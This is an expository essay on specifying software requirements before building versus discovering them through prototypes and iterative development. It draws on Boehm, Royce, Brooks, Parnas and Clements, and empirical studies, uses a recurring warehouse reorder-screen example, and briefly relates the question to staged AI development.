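# Prototyping and iterative development when requirements cannot be specified in advance, in software and in AI

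## Why some requirements cannot be written down in advance

Customers and users often cannot say what a system should do until they see one running. In iterative development, developers therefore work in repeated rounds, each time building a version, letting people try it, and revising it according to what they learn. A prototype is an early, often partial version built for this purpose. Some software engineers hold that developers should still work out and write down what people need before building, because changes become expensive later. Others hold that building something and showing it is often the only reliable way to find out.

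Companies that build AI systems now face the same difficulty. Nobody has written a complete description of a good chatbot answer, so developers train models on people's ratings of sample outputs (reinforcement learning from human feedback), release systems in stages, and fix the faults they find. Critics object that some AI failures may be too severe to learn from afterwards. Both sides rely on ideas that software engineers developed over several decades.

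### Requirements and specifications

A requirement is something that the people affected by a system need it to do or avoid, whether or not anyone has stated it. A specification is a written statement of what the system must do, which someone can check the system against. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) distinguishes the world from the machine. It defines a requirement as a condition in the environment where the system will work, and a specification as a description that gives a programmer enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about that environment. Zave, who wrote several papers with Jackson, goes further and calls the environment "the only thing" where requirements are concerned.

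Facts about the environment have to connect a specification to the requirement it is meant to meet. Let S be the specification, K what the developers believe about the environment, and R the requirement. The specification is adequate if S and K together imply R and K is true. A program can therefore satisfy S and still not meet R, either because K is false or because S leaves something out.

Suppose the manager of a parts warehouse asks for a screen that will tell her what to reorder. She and a programmer agree in writing that it will list every part by part number with the quantity on the shelf, refresh overnight, and load within two seconds. The programmer delivers exactly that. When the manager opens it, she finds 4,000 rows, with the eleven parts that are about to run out scattered among them, and she has to place her order by noon. Several parts look plentiful, but she has already promised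 that stock to customers.

This screen passes verification, which checks a system against its specification, but fails validation, which checks it against what people need. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed the distinction as two questions, which the textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats. The question for validation is "am I building the right product?" and the question for verification is "am I building the product right?"

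Better interviewing would have caught the mistake about promised stock, but it might well have missed the one about row order. The specification assumed that all stock on the shelf was available for sale. The manager knew it wasn't and would have told anyone who asked. But she had agreed to part-number order because her paper ledger used it, and she realized she needed the shortages at the top only after seeing a screen full of irrelevant rows.

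Gaps of both sorts are normal, according to *SWEBOK v4*, the IEEE Computer Society's guide to software engineering knowledge. Users may struggle to describe their tasks or leave out important information, many requirements are tacit, and even careful work may not uncover them all. Besides interviews, the guide suggests that engineers watch people at work or learn the job by doing it themselves, as apprentices would. The programmer would have learned about promised stock from a week of placing orders.

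### "I'll know it when I see it"

The harder sort of gap is called IKIWISI, for "I'll know it when I see it": the user can judge an example but cannot describe the need beforehand. In *Requirements that handle IKIWISI, COTS, and rapid change*, a July 2000 column in IEEE's *Computer* magazine, Boehm described "the good old days", when requirements came before design, cost estimation, planning and programming, and had to meet the straightforward criteria of completeness, consistency, traceability and testability. In his view, three developments had combined to unsettle that approach: IKIWISI, commercial off-the-shelf software (COTS) and the increasing pace of change in information technology. Buyers take COTS largely as it comes, so the packages on sale partly determine what it makes sense to ask for.

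Boehm (2000) wrote in *Spiral Development*, a report published by the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, that users asked what screen layout they require in a new decision-support system will generally reply, "I can't tell you, but I'll know it when I see it (IKIWISI)." He concluded that the requirements for new interactive systems generally cannot be known before implementation, and that developers must work on prototypes, requirements and architecture at the same time.

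Boehm had used the phrase twelve years earlier to make a narrower point. *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement* (Boehm, 1988) surveys the processes then in use before proposing one in which the largest remaining risk determines the next step. One of the existing processes was evolutionary development, in which a working product grows in increments and experience of using it sets the direction. Boehm thought this method "well matched" to users who say they will know what they want when they see it. By 2000 he was using the phrase to reject a general assumption about requirements. He based the later claim on his long experience at the contractor TRW and in acquisitions for the US defence research agency DARPA, not on a count of projects.

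Some practitioners don't welcome the phrase. *Risk reduction through prototyping*, a chapter of the textbook *Software Requirements*, opens with a business analyst who asks a colleague what she wants from a new chemical tracking system and gets the IKIWISI answer, "I'll know it when I see it". According to the chapter, those words chill "the blood of business analysts", who foresee a team guessing at the right software, users rejecting it, and the team guessing again. The worry is reasonable, because a developer can't tell from that answer when the work is finished or what to charge for it.

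### Three reasons a requirement resists statement

IKIWISI is a description of what users say, and several different things can lie behind it.

The user may have no picture of the system yet. The warehouse manager had never had to think about row order on a screen. In 1986, David Parnas and Paul Clements argued that users seldom know exactly what they want and cannot articulate it, as Larman and Basili (2003) paraphrase them in *Iterative and Incremental Development*. Parnas and Clements still considered thorough specification before development the ideal, though an impractical one. This is the mildest of the three difficulties, because almost any plausible example will start the conversation, and a pencil sketch may be enough. It becomes more serious when the problem itself has no settled definition. *Requirements change*, a section of the textbook *Software Engineering*, applies the idea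 of a "wicked" problem, one that nobody can define completely, to large systems. People's understanding of such a problem keeps changing during development, so the requirements have to change too.

Some systems change the work they serve. In his lecture slides *The Requirements Iceberg and Various Icepicks Chipping at It*, the computer scientist Daniel Berry describes a business that automates a task and then gains more customers than the old manual procedure could have handled. The system copes easily, but the business can no longer go back to working by hand, so the system has to meet needs that did not exist when the specification was written. Daily use also prompts users to suggest improvements. Berry attributes most software maintenance to pressures like these rather than to correcting errors. Sketches and more articulate users cannot reveal such needs in advance, because the needs arise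 only once people depend on the system.

Waiting for use to reveal a need may also make the need harder to meet. People devise temporary work-arounds for a system's deficiencies, and these can gradually become fixed constraints, a process Boehm called "information sclerosis" in 1988. In his example, a developer improves some equipment codes, and a user replies that it is a nice change but a committee has just made the current codes the company standard.

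The third difficulty is that a person's judgement can depend on the example in front of them. Boehm's report of 2000 describes a large government organisation that hired TRW in the early 1980s to build an information system for more than a thousand users. The contract required a response time of under one second, based largely on user surveys and a simplified performance analysis. After two thousand pages of requirements had been written, the architects found that only a highly customised design could achieve this. The design needed more than 25 super-minicomputers to predict which data each user would want next and keep copies ready, and it brought the estimated cost to nearly $100 million. The customer and TRW then built and tested a prototype of the user interface, and found that a four-second response would satisfy users 90 percent of the time. A simpler architecture could deliver that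 for $30 million.

For quantities such as response time, *SWEBOK v4* describes a perfection point, beyond which improvement brings no further benefit, and a fail point, beyond which deterioration does no further harm. Between these points, cost usually changes in steps, and the best level is the one where value exceeds cost by the most. The one-second design cost about $70 million more than the four-second design, so it was the better purchase only if the three seconds saved were worth more than that to the customer. Nobody answering a survey had any reason to make that comparison. The guide calls explicit numerical requirements "usually arbitrary" largely because they often reflect what a client feels entitled to ask for at the price.

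The TRW case comes from a single project, and the person who described it was recommending a method. Users were content with a slower system once they tried one, but by then the customer had also seen the price of the fast one, so the case doesn't separate the two effects. Still, it shows that a requirement can be stated confidently, precisely and testably and be wrong about what users need. If users' judgement depends on the example they are shown, it also depends on the developers who choose the example. A warehouse manager who is shown a table may ask for a different sort order. If she is shown a chart instead, she may ask for different colours and never think of a table.

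### The waterfall process and Royce's advice

These difficulties most threaten the sequential process that software engineers call the waterfall. Developers finish each stage before starting the next, moving from requirements to design, code, testing and operation. Boehm traces the waterfall's origins to large projects such as SAGE, the American air defence system, whose developers had recognised by 1956 the problems caused by writing code before thinking about requirements. By 1988, he wrote, the waterfall had become the basis of most software acquisition standards in government and industry. According to *SWEBOK v4*, the requirements in a waterfall life cycle should be complete when the requirements phase ends. Agile methods, which work in short cycles and let users' reactions shape each one, leave the requirements open until the end of the project.

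In the 2000 report Boehm listed what has to be true for a strict sequence to succeed:

1. People can know the requirements before implementation.
2. The requirements have no unresolved, high-risk implications, for instance for cost, performance or safety.
3. They will not change much, either during development or afterwards.
4. They match the expectations of everyone with a key stake, including users, customers, maintainers and investors.
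5. The developers understand which architecture will do the job.
6. There is enough calendar time to proceed in order.

The first assumption fails when users have no picture of the system, and the third fails when the system changes its own surroundings. In Boehm's analysis, the one-second requirement violated the second, fourth and fifth. When all six assumptions hold, however, he thought that leaving the requirements unwritten was a risk. His 1988 article names compilers and secure operating systems as software for which fully elaborated early documents work best.

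*Managing the Development of Large Software Systems*, a 1970 conference paper by Winston Royce, is usually cited as the source of the waterfall model. Royce, who had spent nine years on software for spacecraft missions, set out seven steps: system requirements, software requirements, analysis, program design, coding, testing and operations. Ideally, developers would never have to backtrack more than one step. But Royce wrote that carrying out the process this way "is risky and invites failure", because testing comes near the end and is the first time developers observe timing, storage and data transfer instead of analysing them. If the program fails testing, they must either redesign it substantially or change the requirements, and Royce warned that the schedule or cost could overrun by up to 100 percent.

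Royce proposed five additions. Program designers should produce a preliminary design before detailed analysis starts. The team should document everything. Royce wanted "ruthless enforcement" of this, and thought that $5 million of software needed a specification of about 1,500 pages, compared with 30 pages for hardware at the same price. Managers should plan and monitor the testing. The customer should take part formally at several points before delivery. If the program is the first of its kind, the team should build it twice and deliver the second version. A 30-month project might spend 10 months on this pilot, and a 12-month project perhaps three.

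Larman and Basili call it a mistake to treat this paper as the model of the single-pass waterfall, and the text supports them. They also quote Royce's son Walker, a contributor to iterative methods, who recalled his father as "always a proponent of iterative, incremental, evolutionary development". Royce did not go quite that far in the paper. He called the sequential approach fundamentally sound, and he justified the pilot by the need to study "timing, storage, etc." precisely, because he thought human judgement on such matters was invariably too optimistic. His pilot was meant to test whether a design would work on the machine, not to discover what users need. He came closest to the problem of discovering needs in his advice on customers, where he observed that what a program will do is open to wide interpretation even after people have agreed on it. His remedy was to have the customer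 commit earlier. An early commitment settles the contract, but it does not help a customer who cannot yet judge the system to find out what he needs.

Developers can measure storage and timing in a simulation without risking harm to anyone. To find a need that appears only in use, they must involve people, and sometimes the work those people depend on. Trying out a paper sketch of the warehouse screen risks nothing, but trying out the finished screen risks a week's orders, and trying out a system that a business can no longer do without risks the business itself. Developers therefore have to decide what is acceptable to put into use in order to find such needs.

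## The case for specifying before building

Engineers who want a full specification first regard trials as an expensive way to learn what careful analysis would have shown on paper. *Specify First or Build First?*, Kwan and Berry's survey of empirical studies, presents this position as one side of a debate that had already lasted more than thirty years. Software engineering researchers find it illogical to start programming before anyone knows what to program. Programmers and their managers answer that requirements keep changing even after they are written down, so writing them down only delays the work. The researchers reply that requirements change mainly because nobody worked out the details and the specification was full of errors. They argue that developers who found those errors first would face far fewer changes while coding, and would also finish sooner, because an error costs much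 less to fix on paper than in a delivered system.

The promised stock in the warehouse example is the sort of error they mean, since a few questions would have exposed it. Such errors may be common. Berry's slides, *The Requirements Iceberg and Various Icepicks Chipping at It*, cite Boehm's 1981 estimate that 65 to 75 percent of all errors found in software originate in the requirements and design stages. But that share may include requirements errors that no interview would have caught, like the row order on the manager's screen.

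Berry also describes a 1988 experiment in which Martin and Tsai tested how many errors reviewers can find by reading alone. The test document was a polished ten-page set of requirements for a centralised railway traffic controller. Its writer, a professional traffic controller who had become a programmer, expected reviewers to find one or two errors. Ten teams of four software engineers read it as if they were about to build the system, and together they found 92 errors, some very serious. This is good evidence for reading a specification closely before coding. But the average team found only 35.5 of the 92, and the fewest teams found the most severe errors. A real project usually has one team, and the average team here would have started building with more than half of the known errors still in the document.

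### What a late repair costs

Correcting a specification late is expensive because one sentence can turn into hundreds of lines of code, dozens of test cases and many pages of user documentation, and the developer has to correct all of those as well. Kwan and Berry put the cost of fixing an error after deployment at about 200 times the cost of fixing it during requirements work, citing Boehm's 1981 textbook *Software Engineering Economics*.

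In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues traced nearly every citation for the delayed issue effect to Boehm's book or his related work. Boehm first reported the effect in 1976, when programmers still used punch cards, and his book combined figures from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. The original studies did not publish their data points, and two do not make clear whether "cost" means effort or money. Boehm also had evidence that the curve was flatter for small projects. At later workshops, participants from Toshiba and IBM reported ratios of 137 and 117 to one for large projects, again without the raw data. A 2004 report on NASA projects listed nine references for the effect, but Menzies and colleagues found that only Boehm's book rested on real project data. Most of the others were invented examples or exercises.

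They then looked for the effect in 171 projects that finished between 2006 and 2014. All the teams used the Team Software Process, a method from the Software Engineering Institute, which employed two of the four researchers. Developers following it log their working time in minutes and record the stages at which they introduced and removed each defect. To estimate how long a fix took, the researchers divided the time spent on a review or test by the number of defects it found.

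Errors introduced during requirements work took a median of 13 minutes to fix in a requirements review, 10 in unit testing (tests of single components), 33 in integration testing and 24 in system testing. Repair times varied so widely that these differences were not statistically significant. The only significant increase was for errors made during project planning, which took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 in unit testing. The 90th percentile for requirements errors rose from 42 minutes in a requirements review to 126 in system testing, a modest increase even among the slowest repairs. Menzies and colleagues concluded that errors do not always take longer to fix when they are found later. They suggested that any such increase might be specific to older technology, confined to very large systems, or reduced by modern tools and methods.

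Their projects were small, with medians of six people, 61 days and about 4,200 lines of code, whereas Boehm's steep curve came from large systems. Their records also stop at delivery, so they provide no direct test of the 200-fold figure. The researchers answer that the older studies reported steep increases well before delivery, including a 40-fold increase by acceptance testing in one widely copied chart, and that they found nothing similar in their own data. This is a fair answer to anyone who applies the old curve to a small modern project.

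However, the study offers little evidence about needs that nobody has recognised. The researchers reported a combination of stages only if it had at least 30 defects, and they have no entry for requirements errors removed in acceptance testing, when users try the system. Fewer than 30 of the tens of thousands of logged defects were therefore of this kind. The study mostly measures how quickly developers correct mistakes they can recognise themselves, not what a business spends to change a habit it has built around a faulty system, such as using the equipment codes that a committee had made the company standard.

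The result also counts against specifying first, because if a small team can fix a requirements error in half an hour shortly before delivery, it can reasonably discover some of its requirements by building.

### Study time and cost overruns at NASA

Kwan and Berry also cite cost evidence from NASA, where W. Gruhl compared 25 projects, including the Hubble Space Telescope and the Voyager probes. For each project, he plotted the share of development cost spent on the study phase, before development officially began, against the percentage by which the project overran its budget. Projects that spent a larger share on study overran less. At the extremes, a project that spent 4 percent could overrun by 165 percent, and one that spent 23 percent could overrun by as little as 20 percent.

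Kwan and Berry offer two explanations for why longer study of requirements goes with smaller cost overruns, and suspect that both are partly right. Longer study may help engineers understand the requirements better, so that they make fewer costly errors. Or it may only give managers a better estimate. Suppose a satellite will cost $150 million however long the requirements are studied. If managers estimate $100 million after a hasty study, the project will overrun by 50 percent. If they estimate $140 million after a longer one, it will overrun by 7 percent, though the satellite costs the same. To tell how much each explanation contributes, researchers would have to compare the final costs of similar projects, but a one-off project such as Hubble has no similar project to compare it with.

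The arithmetic may also exaggerate the pattern. If Gruhl calculated the study share from final rather than planned development cost, an overrun would automatically lower a project's share. In any case, overrun only measures spending against a budget, so a mission could finish on budget and still deliver something its users did not need.

### Proving things about a specification

A formal specification describes in mathematical notation what a program must do, so engineers can prove statements about it before any code exists. Specifying before building should therefore help most when the specification is formal.

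One example is CDIS, an information display system of about 200,000 lines of code that the British company Praxis built for the UK Civil Aviation Authority. Three parts of the system had formal designs and the fourth had an informal one. According to Kwan and Berry's summary of *Investigating the influence of formal methods* (Pfleeger and Hatton, 1997), the formal and informal parts needed almost the same number of changes during development, 19.6 and 21.0 per thousand lines of code. The difference was larger after delivery, when the formal parts needed 0.12 changes per module and the informal part needed 0.27.

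The informal part was the user interface. Different developers wrote it, and its requirements would have been the hardest for users to state in advance. Some of the extra changes after delivery may therefore have come from users seeing the screens for the first time, and more mathematics would not have prevented those changes. Kwan and Berry conclude that interfaces especially need prototypes, because specification techniques are poorly suited to describing how people will interact with a system. Pfleeger and Hatton found no compelling quantitative evidence that formal methods alone produced better code. They also warn that engineers tend to evaluate a method only after using it, which makes careful measurement difficult.

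The other case is SHOLIS, which warns crews on British naval ships when conditions exceed the safe limits for a helicopter to take off or land. According to King, Hammond and colleagues, in *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, the engineers started from more than 4,000 requirement statements in English. They turned these into a 300-page specification, partly in the mathematical notation Z, and carried out about 150 proofs at that level. Some proofs checked that the specification was consistent. Others checked safety properties, for example that a warning always follows when a sensor reading goes outside the limits. Kwan and Berry reproduce the project's figures for the faults that each activity found and the effort it took:

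| Activity | Share of faults found | Share of project effort |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the specification | 16% | 2.5% |
| Proofs about the code | 5.25% | 4.5% |
| Unit testing | 15.75% | 25% |
| System validation testing | 21.5% | 9.5% |

The specification proofs found 0.54 faults per day of work, about nine times the 0.06 found by unit testing. The engineers had experience with formal methods, which King and colleagues considered important, and all the figures come from one project. Ladkin (2016), in *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects*, wrote that the data were also old and that engineers had since become better at using formal techniques, which would strengthen the case for proof.

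Validation testing still found more faults than the proofs did, and most of these had originated in the requirements phase. One should expect this, because in the previous section's terms, a proof can show that a specification S is coherent and that S together with the stated beliefs K implies a stated requirement R, but not that K is true or that R is what the crew needs. Every proof would still succeed if a crew needed warnings a minute earlier than the English requirements specified.

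### Eleven versions of a manual

Kwan and Berry report a smaller project whose early work focused on the customer's needs. Lihua Ou was writing a drawing program called WD-Pic for Berry, who asked her to write its specification as a user's manual. She had commercial development experience and planned two months for requirements and seven for implementation, testing and a buffer. Berry kept asking her to revise the manual, and she spent 4.9 months on eleven versions, worrying that she could no longer get back on schedule. Design, coding and testing then took only 4.1 months. She finished in the ten months she had planned, including one month of preparation, and also had time to move the program from Solaris to Windows.

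Berry had already used prototypes of WD-Pic that earlier students had built. Kwan and Berry call this the main threat to the study's validity, since he knew unusually well what he wanted and his requirements hardly changed. The project also had only one customer and one developer. The early prototypes may have uncovered many of the needs that Ou then wrote down, in which case the project shows the value of specifying after somebody has built something. The manual also worked somewhat like a prototype, because Berry could read in each version what he would see and do, and object. Some revisions were extensive, which suggests that Ou and Berry had misunderstood each other badly and that eleven rounds on paper took less work than rounds in code would have.

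Something similar happened on a national power plant control system, where Arnis Daugulis and his analysts wrote a specification, found there was no money to build it, and revised it instead of waiting. While writing the second version, they realised that a project based on the first would have been a disaster. Money ran short again, and they wrote a third version around off-the-shelf software that other power plants already used. The final system stayed within budget but went live almost six months late, partly because of poor management.

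Few managers let the analysis run that long, and Kwan and Berry use an imagined case to explain why. A manager has a realistic ten-month schedule and is used to requirements taking about a tenth of a project. When requirements are still unfinished in the third month, she concludes that the project will need thirty months or more and orders the team to start coding. They finish in fifteen months after constant trouble. Kwan and Berry argue that the team would have finished in ten if she had waited another month or two, but that after this experience she can never believe it. Her reaction is plausible, but the predicted saving depends on errors being a hundred times cheaper to fix early, and Menzies and colleagues found nothing close to that difference before delivery in small projects.

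### Documents for a process nobody follows

Parnas and Clements, in *A Rational Design Process*, defend specification without claiming that anyone can finish it before building begins. They describe an ideal process in which designers derive a program from its requirements as mathematicians derive theorems from axioms, but they think no system has ever been built that way. They give seven reasons, the first of which is that customers cannot say what they want. Developers discover important details only while building, can't keep all of them in mind at once, make mistakes, and reuse favourite ideas and old code. Outside events also change the requirements during the project.

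Parnas and Clements advise developers to "fake it" by writing the documents that the ideal process would have produced, in the same order as far as they can, and correcting them whenever they backtrack. The finished documents will then look as though the developers had been rational throughout. Parnas and Clements compare this to mathematics, where the published proof is usually much tidier than the first one found. They also want developers to record which alternatives they rejected and why, so that a maintainer years later does not have to guess.

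Even when the requirements are incomplete, a requirements document gives testers a basis for their tests and preserves knowledge when people leave. Parnas and Clements also want to stop programmers from making requirements decisions by accident. A programmer has to put something at the top of a list, and without a document nobody may notice that this was a decision about the user's work. As evidence that the effort is worthwhile, they cite a requirements document written in 1978 for the software of the A-7E, a US Navy aircraft, which testers still used to choose their tests years after the software went into service.

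Developers can write a specification before they have all the information. They should mark each gap in the document and continue on the assumption that the answer will change. They should also list the changes they consider likely and confine the affected decisions to small parts of the program. The warehouse programmer could have written that rows would follow part-number order, that the manager had not yet seen this order on a screen, and that he would keep the sorting code separate. Changing the order would then have taken him minutes.

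The manager had no reason to doubt the row order, though. Parnas and Clements recommend that developers draft the document and that users review and approve it, but he had already approved part-number order. TRW's customer had likewise put a one-second response time into the contract. Neither had marked a gap, because neither knew there was one until they had a screen in front of them.

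## The case for discovering requirements through use

Engineers who prefer to build early think the warehouse manager and TRW's customer were typical. They see a specification as a guess about what people need, which people can check only once something is running. In his essay *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) called it "really impossible" for a client, even with an engineer's help, to specify a modern software product completely and correctly before trying some versions of it.

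Brooks wrote that clients usually do not know which questions they have to answer and have almost never thought about the problem in enough detail to specify it. Asking for a copy of the old manual system doesn't help, because nobody wants exactly that. People also find it hard to imagine from a description how software will behave. In his view, much of the work of building a program is "the debugging of the specification".

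Brooks acknowledges exceptions to his claim that requirements are impossible to specify in advance. People can describe a sorting problem or some differential equations directly, because a few parameters are enough to define them. He thought such cases were rare among ordinary systems, but he gave no count.

Hunt (2003) reminds programmers in *Inadequate Requirements* that other trades manage with incomplete instructions. By one estimate, only about 10 percent of what a classical performance requires is on the page, and musicians learn to supply the rest. But the warehouse programmer, who had never placed an order for parts, had no equivalent of the years of training that let a violinist fill those gaps.

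Swartout and Balzer (1982), in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, argued that even a client who knew exactly what they wanted could not finish a specification before building began, because building changes it. The available technology can force a change. A programmer who stores a stack (a pile of items that a program adds to and removes from at the top) in a fixed block of memory may have to impose a depth limit that nobody had specified. The technology can also make an improvement possible. A programmer writing the search command for a text editor may reuse an existing pattern-matching routine, find that it handles wild cards, and add them to the specification. The warehouse programmer might discover that his stock database logs every withdrawal, and could therefore show how fast each part is selling. The manager would not have asked for this because her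 paper ledger could not show it.

Parnas and Clements told developers to correct their documents whenever they backtracked, so they could accept Swartout and Balzer's examples. The examples are evidence against completing a specification before coding, but they are compatible with maintaining one throughout development.

Daniel McCracken and Michael Jackson wanted a larger change. Their paper "Life-Cycle Concept Considered Harmful" (1982) appeared when "life cycle" usually meant the waterfall. According to Fisher's summary in *Application Software Prototyping and Fourth Generation Languages* (1987), a guide for the US National Bureau of Standards, they complained that life cycles did nothing to improve communication between users and developers, left users out after the definition phases, and ignored the possibility that users might develop software themselves. Life cycles also assumed that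 people can specify requirements beforehand, which McCracken and Jackson thought had never been true.

Fisher also reprints an email exchange in which one programmer concludes that, because trial and error is unavoidable, developers should make their "inevitable mistakes as early as possible".

### Building one to throw away

Brooks had given similar advice in *The Mythical Man-Month*, his 1975 book on managing software projects: "plan to throw one away; you will, anyhow." He borrowed the idea from chemical engineers, who build a pilot plant before moving from the laboratory to a full-size factory. Anderson (2000), in *The Mythical Man-Month (Part 3)*, repeats to his students the example of desalting 10,000 gallons of water a day in a pilot plant before trying 2,000,000. Brooks thought a software team would discard its first system anyway, and could choose only whether to plan for that or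 to deliver the system to customers first.

A throwaway prototype is a much smaller thing than a pilot plant. Fisher sets out a procedure by Hassan Gomaa, an early advocate of the method:

1. Analysts write a preliminary set of requirements, which serves as a baseline.
2. A small team builds the prototype quickly, in a language suited to rapid work, and concentrates on the user interface.
3. Users try it in their own workplace.
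4. The team changes the prototype in response to their comments as fast as it can.
5. Analysts revise the baseline requirements to include what everyone has learned.
6. Developers design and build the real system from the revised requirements, in the traditional sequence.

In the second step, the team builds the main tasks and skips nearly everything else. Brooks allowed a prototype to omit such things as exceptions, invalid inputs and clean shutdowns, and to be slower or larger than the final product. Developers also commonly leave out security, backups and training. They should choose which parts to build based on what they want to find out. *What do Prototypes Prototype?* (Houde and Hill, 1997) advises designers to concentrate on the product's role in people's lives if that is still unclear, and on its look and feel if the role is already clear.

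Karl Wiegers, co-author of the textbook *Software Requirements*, gives rules for testing a prototype in *Perfect Your Requirements and Designs With Prototypes*, published by Modern Analyst. He prefers evaluators who had no part in the design, because they see the prototype as new users would. The developers write a script of tasks, insert questions at chosen points, and tell the evaluators which aspects they are testing. They must not coach the evaluators, because a developer who shows someone where to click won't learn whether that person could have found the button alone.

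Writers disagree about when to stop prototyping. In Fisher's summary, Dearnley and Mayhew stop once developers have learned enough to complete the analysis or design, while Bernard Boar continues until users agree that the prototype fits the service they need. Boar's rule protects users better, but they can keep asking for improvements indefinitely. The trade publication *EDP Analyzer* suggested fixing the length of each trial in advance, which at least limits the cost.

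A prototype has to cost little for prototyping to make sense. *Prototyping as a Tool in the Specification of User Requirements* (Gomaa and Scott, 1981) presented prototyping as an aid to writing the specification. Gomaa wrote about prototyping again in 1983, this time for a real-time process control system in manufacturing, and Fisher cites him for the condition that a prototype should cost less than 10 percent of full development. Royce's pilot took much more work because it had to resemble the finished program, while an interface prototype can run slowly and store almost nothing. If TRW's interface prototype had cost 10 percent of the simpler system, it would still have saved more than twenty times its price. On a project whose first specification was already right, spending the same 10 percent would only have confirmed the specification.

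Gomaa's fifth step produces a requirements document, and Fisher insists that prototyping does not remove the need for thorough analysis, so the throwaway prototype is compatible with specifying first. Berry and Wing (1984) suggested that specifying first and prototyping first may succeed for the same reason, which is that the team is thinking carefully about the problem for the second time when it implements the system. Ou's eleven versions of the WD-Pic manual fit this explanation. The warehouse example fits it less well, since the programmer could have thought about part-number order twice without learning that the manager would hate it.

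In 1995, Brooks wrote that the biggest mistake in his advice to build one system to throw away was that it "implicitly assumes the classical sequential or waterfall model" (quoted in safnet's *Mythical Man-Month*, 2011, a series of blog posts on his book). A team that builds a whole system, discards it and builds another still gives users only one chance to correct it before the final delivery. According to Anderson's *20th Anniversary Reflections* (2000), Brooks had come to see the system to throw away as a rapid prototype, and wanted user feedback and incremental development throughout.

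### Exploring, experimenting and evolving

According to Fisher, Christiane Floyd's 1984 paper "A Systematic Look at Prototyping" sorts prototypes into three classes by purpose. One of these, exploratory prototyping, clarifies what people want and helps them choose between alternatives. A course page at the University of Missouri - St. Louis recommends it when the analyst knows little about the business and the user knows little about what computers can do. Developers generally discard the prototype because they could not know beforehand where the exploration would lead.

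Experimental prototyping tests a proposed solution before anyone spends heavily on it. TRW's response-time trial is an example. Developers may build a screen with no real data behind it, or a skeleton with a few working functions that users try on some of their normal tasks. The developers may then discard the prototype or develop it into the product.

In evolutionary prototyping, developers plan from the start to keep the system and adapt it as requirements change. Exploratory and experimental prototypes are little use for finding the needs that Berry described, which arise only after a business has come to depend on a system. To find those needs, developers have to keep changing a system that people use in their work.

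### Growing a system

An evolutionary prototype deliberately starts out as less than the intended system. In *Software evolution through iterative prototyping*, Goldman and Narayanaswamy have developers first compromise on performance, functionality or the user interface, then develop the prototype towards the system they had envisaged. Brooks, following a proposal by Harlan Mills of IBM, wanted the program to run from the beginning, even if it only called subprograms that did nothing. The team would then replace these one at a time, so there would always be a working system to try.

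In McCracken and Jackson's version, users do productive work with the prototype from the earliest stage, rather than just giving opinions on it, while an analyst watches for places where it does not fit the job. Tom Gilb, a consultant who promoted the approach in the 1970s, argued that every step also needs a clear measure of success and a previous working version to return to if it fails.

Vic Basili and Joe Turner described in 1975 how a team built a base system for a family of compilers in 17 iterations over 20 months. Larman and Basili report that the team analysed each version from the user's and the developer's side, and used what it learned to change both the language requirements and the design. Boehm had thought that compilers suit full early specification, so the project is hard to reconcile with any rule that assigns a method to a type of program. The project also had no natural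 end. An evolutionary team stops when further changes are no longer worth making or the money runs out, and the Missouri course page lists "never ending development" among the dangers of the approach.

Larger systems have grown this way too. IBM built the main flight software for the US space shuttle in 17 iterations over 31 months, averaging about eight weeks each, because the requirements kept changing. It delivered software for a US Navy helicopter system in 45 monthly instalments, and Mills wrote that every one was "on time and under budget". Mills worked for the division that built it, and Larman and Basili were compiling a history and did not compare methods. These projects therefore show that teams can develop serious software iteratively, but not that another method would have done worse. Several of the early projects in Larman and Basili's history also began with a substantial specification.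 Brooks's own evidence came mostly from the classroom, where he found that student teams could produce far more complex programs in four months by growing them than by building them.

### One agile cycle

Agile methods make this practice routine. The team keeps a backlog, an ordered list of things the software might do, each described in a sentence or two. Someone who represents the users orders the list, with the most valuable items at the top.

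The team takes as many items from the top of the backlog as it expects to finish in one iteration, usually one to six weeks. It designs, codes and tests them together and ends with working software that is ready to use. At a review, users try the new features and object to what is wrong. Their representative then adds, drops and reorders items in the backlog, and the next iteration starts from the new top. Nobody has to describe the items at the bottom in detail, since they may never reach the top.

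In place of a requirements document, the team uses backlog items as reminders to discuss what is needed and tests to record the outcome. In *Clarity Up Front*, a discussion on a programmers' wiki, one contributor gives a strong version of the position held in Extreme Programming, an agile method, that user stories (short descriptions of what users want) and tests of the code together form the specification. For the warehouse, a story might read "show me first what will run out first". One of its tests might check that a part with 40 pieces on the shelf, 35 of them promised, and sales of five a day is shown with one day's stock left.

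The team can check the program against that test, so the test is a specification in the full sense. They wrote it for one feature, just before building that feature, instead of writing hundreds of tests at the beginning. The test lacks the explanation that Parnas and Clements wanted for later maintainers. For example, it can specify the order of the rows without recording that the manager tried part-number order and rejected it.

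### Three rounds on one screen

Suppose the warehouse had worked in two-week iterations, with the shortage list at the top of the backlog. In the first version, the programmer sorts the list by how many pieces of each part are on the shelf, fewest first. At the review, the manager sees a pump housing at the top, with three left, though she sells only two a year. Far below it are 200 bolts that will be gone by Thursday. She had asked for parts that were "about to run out", and both of them had taken this to mean a low number, but she needed to know how many days each part would last. She also notices a part that looks plentiful and says she has already promised most of it.

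The second version subtracts promised stock and sorts by days remaining, using the withdrawals the database already logs. This time she places Monday's real order from it. The list is right, but the order takes her an hour because she has to copy the rows onto a separate sheet for each supplier. One supplier won't deliver below a minimum amount, so she has to search the list for something to add. She would have approved this version if she had only looked at the screen in a meeting.

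In the third version, the programmer groups the parts by supplier and adds a button that sends the order. It works well until the manager takes a day off. The parts she ordered the day before have not arrived, so the system still lists them as short, and her deputy orders them all again. The manager had always remembered which parts were on order and had never thought of this as information the system needed.

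The manager noticed the first error just by looking at the screen. The second appeared when she had a real order to place, and the third only after two people had placed real orders on successive days, by which time the business had paid for a double delivery. Someone who had worked beside her for a week would probably have learned about suppliers and orders in transit, so engineers who specify first can fairly say they would have found both requirements. The advantage of working in rounds was that the programmer did not need to know beforehand what to look for.

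### Where prototyping goes wrong

Working prototypes tend to be hard to discard. Fisher mentions documented cases in which users refused to give one up, and Wiegers describes customers and managers who press for release because the prototype looks "almost done". He warns that the team then spends extra effort maintaining and supporting flimsy code. The usual remedy is to decide at the start whether the prototype will be kept. Developers who intend to discard it should put as little work into it as possible, perhaps only paper sketches, and those who intend to keep it should write production-quality code from the first day.

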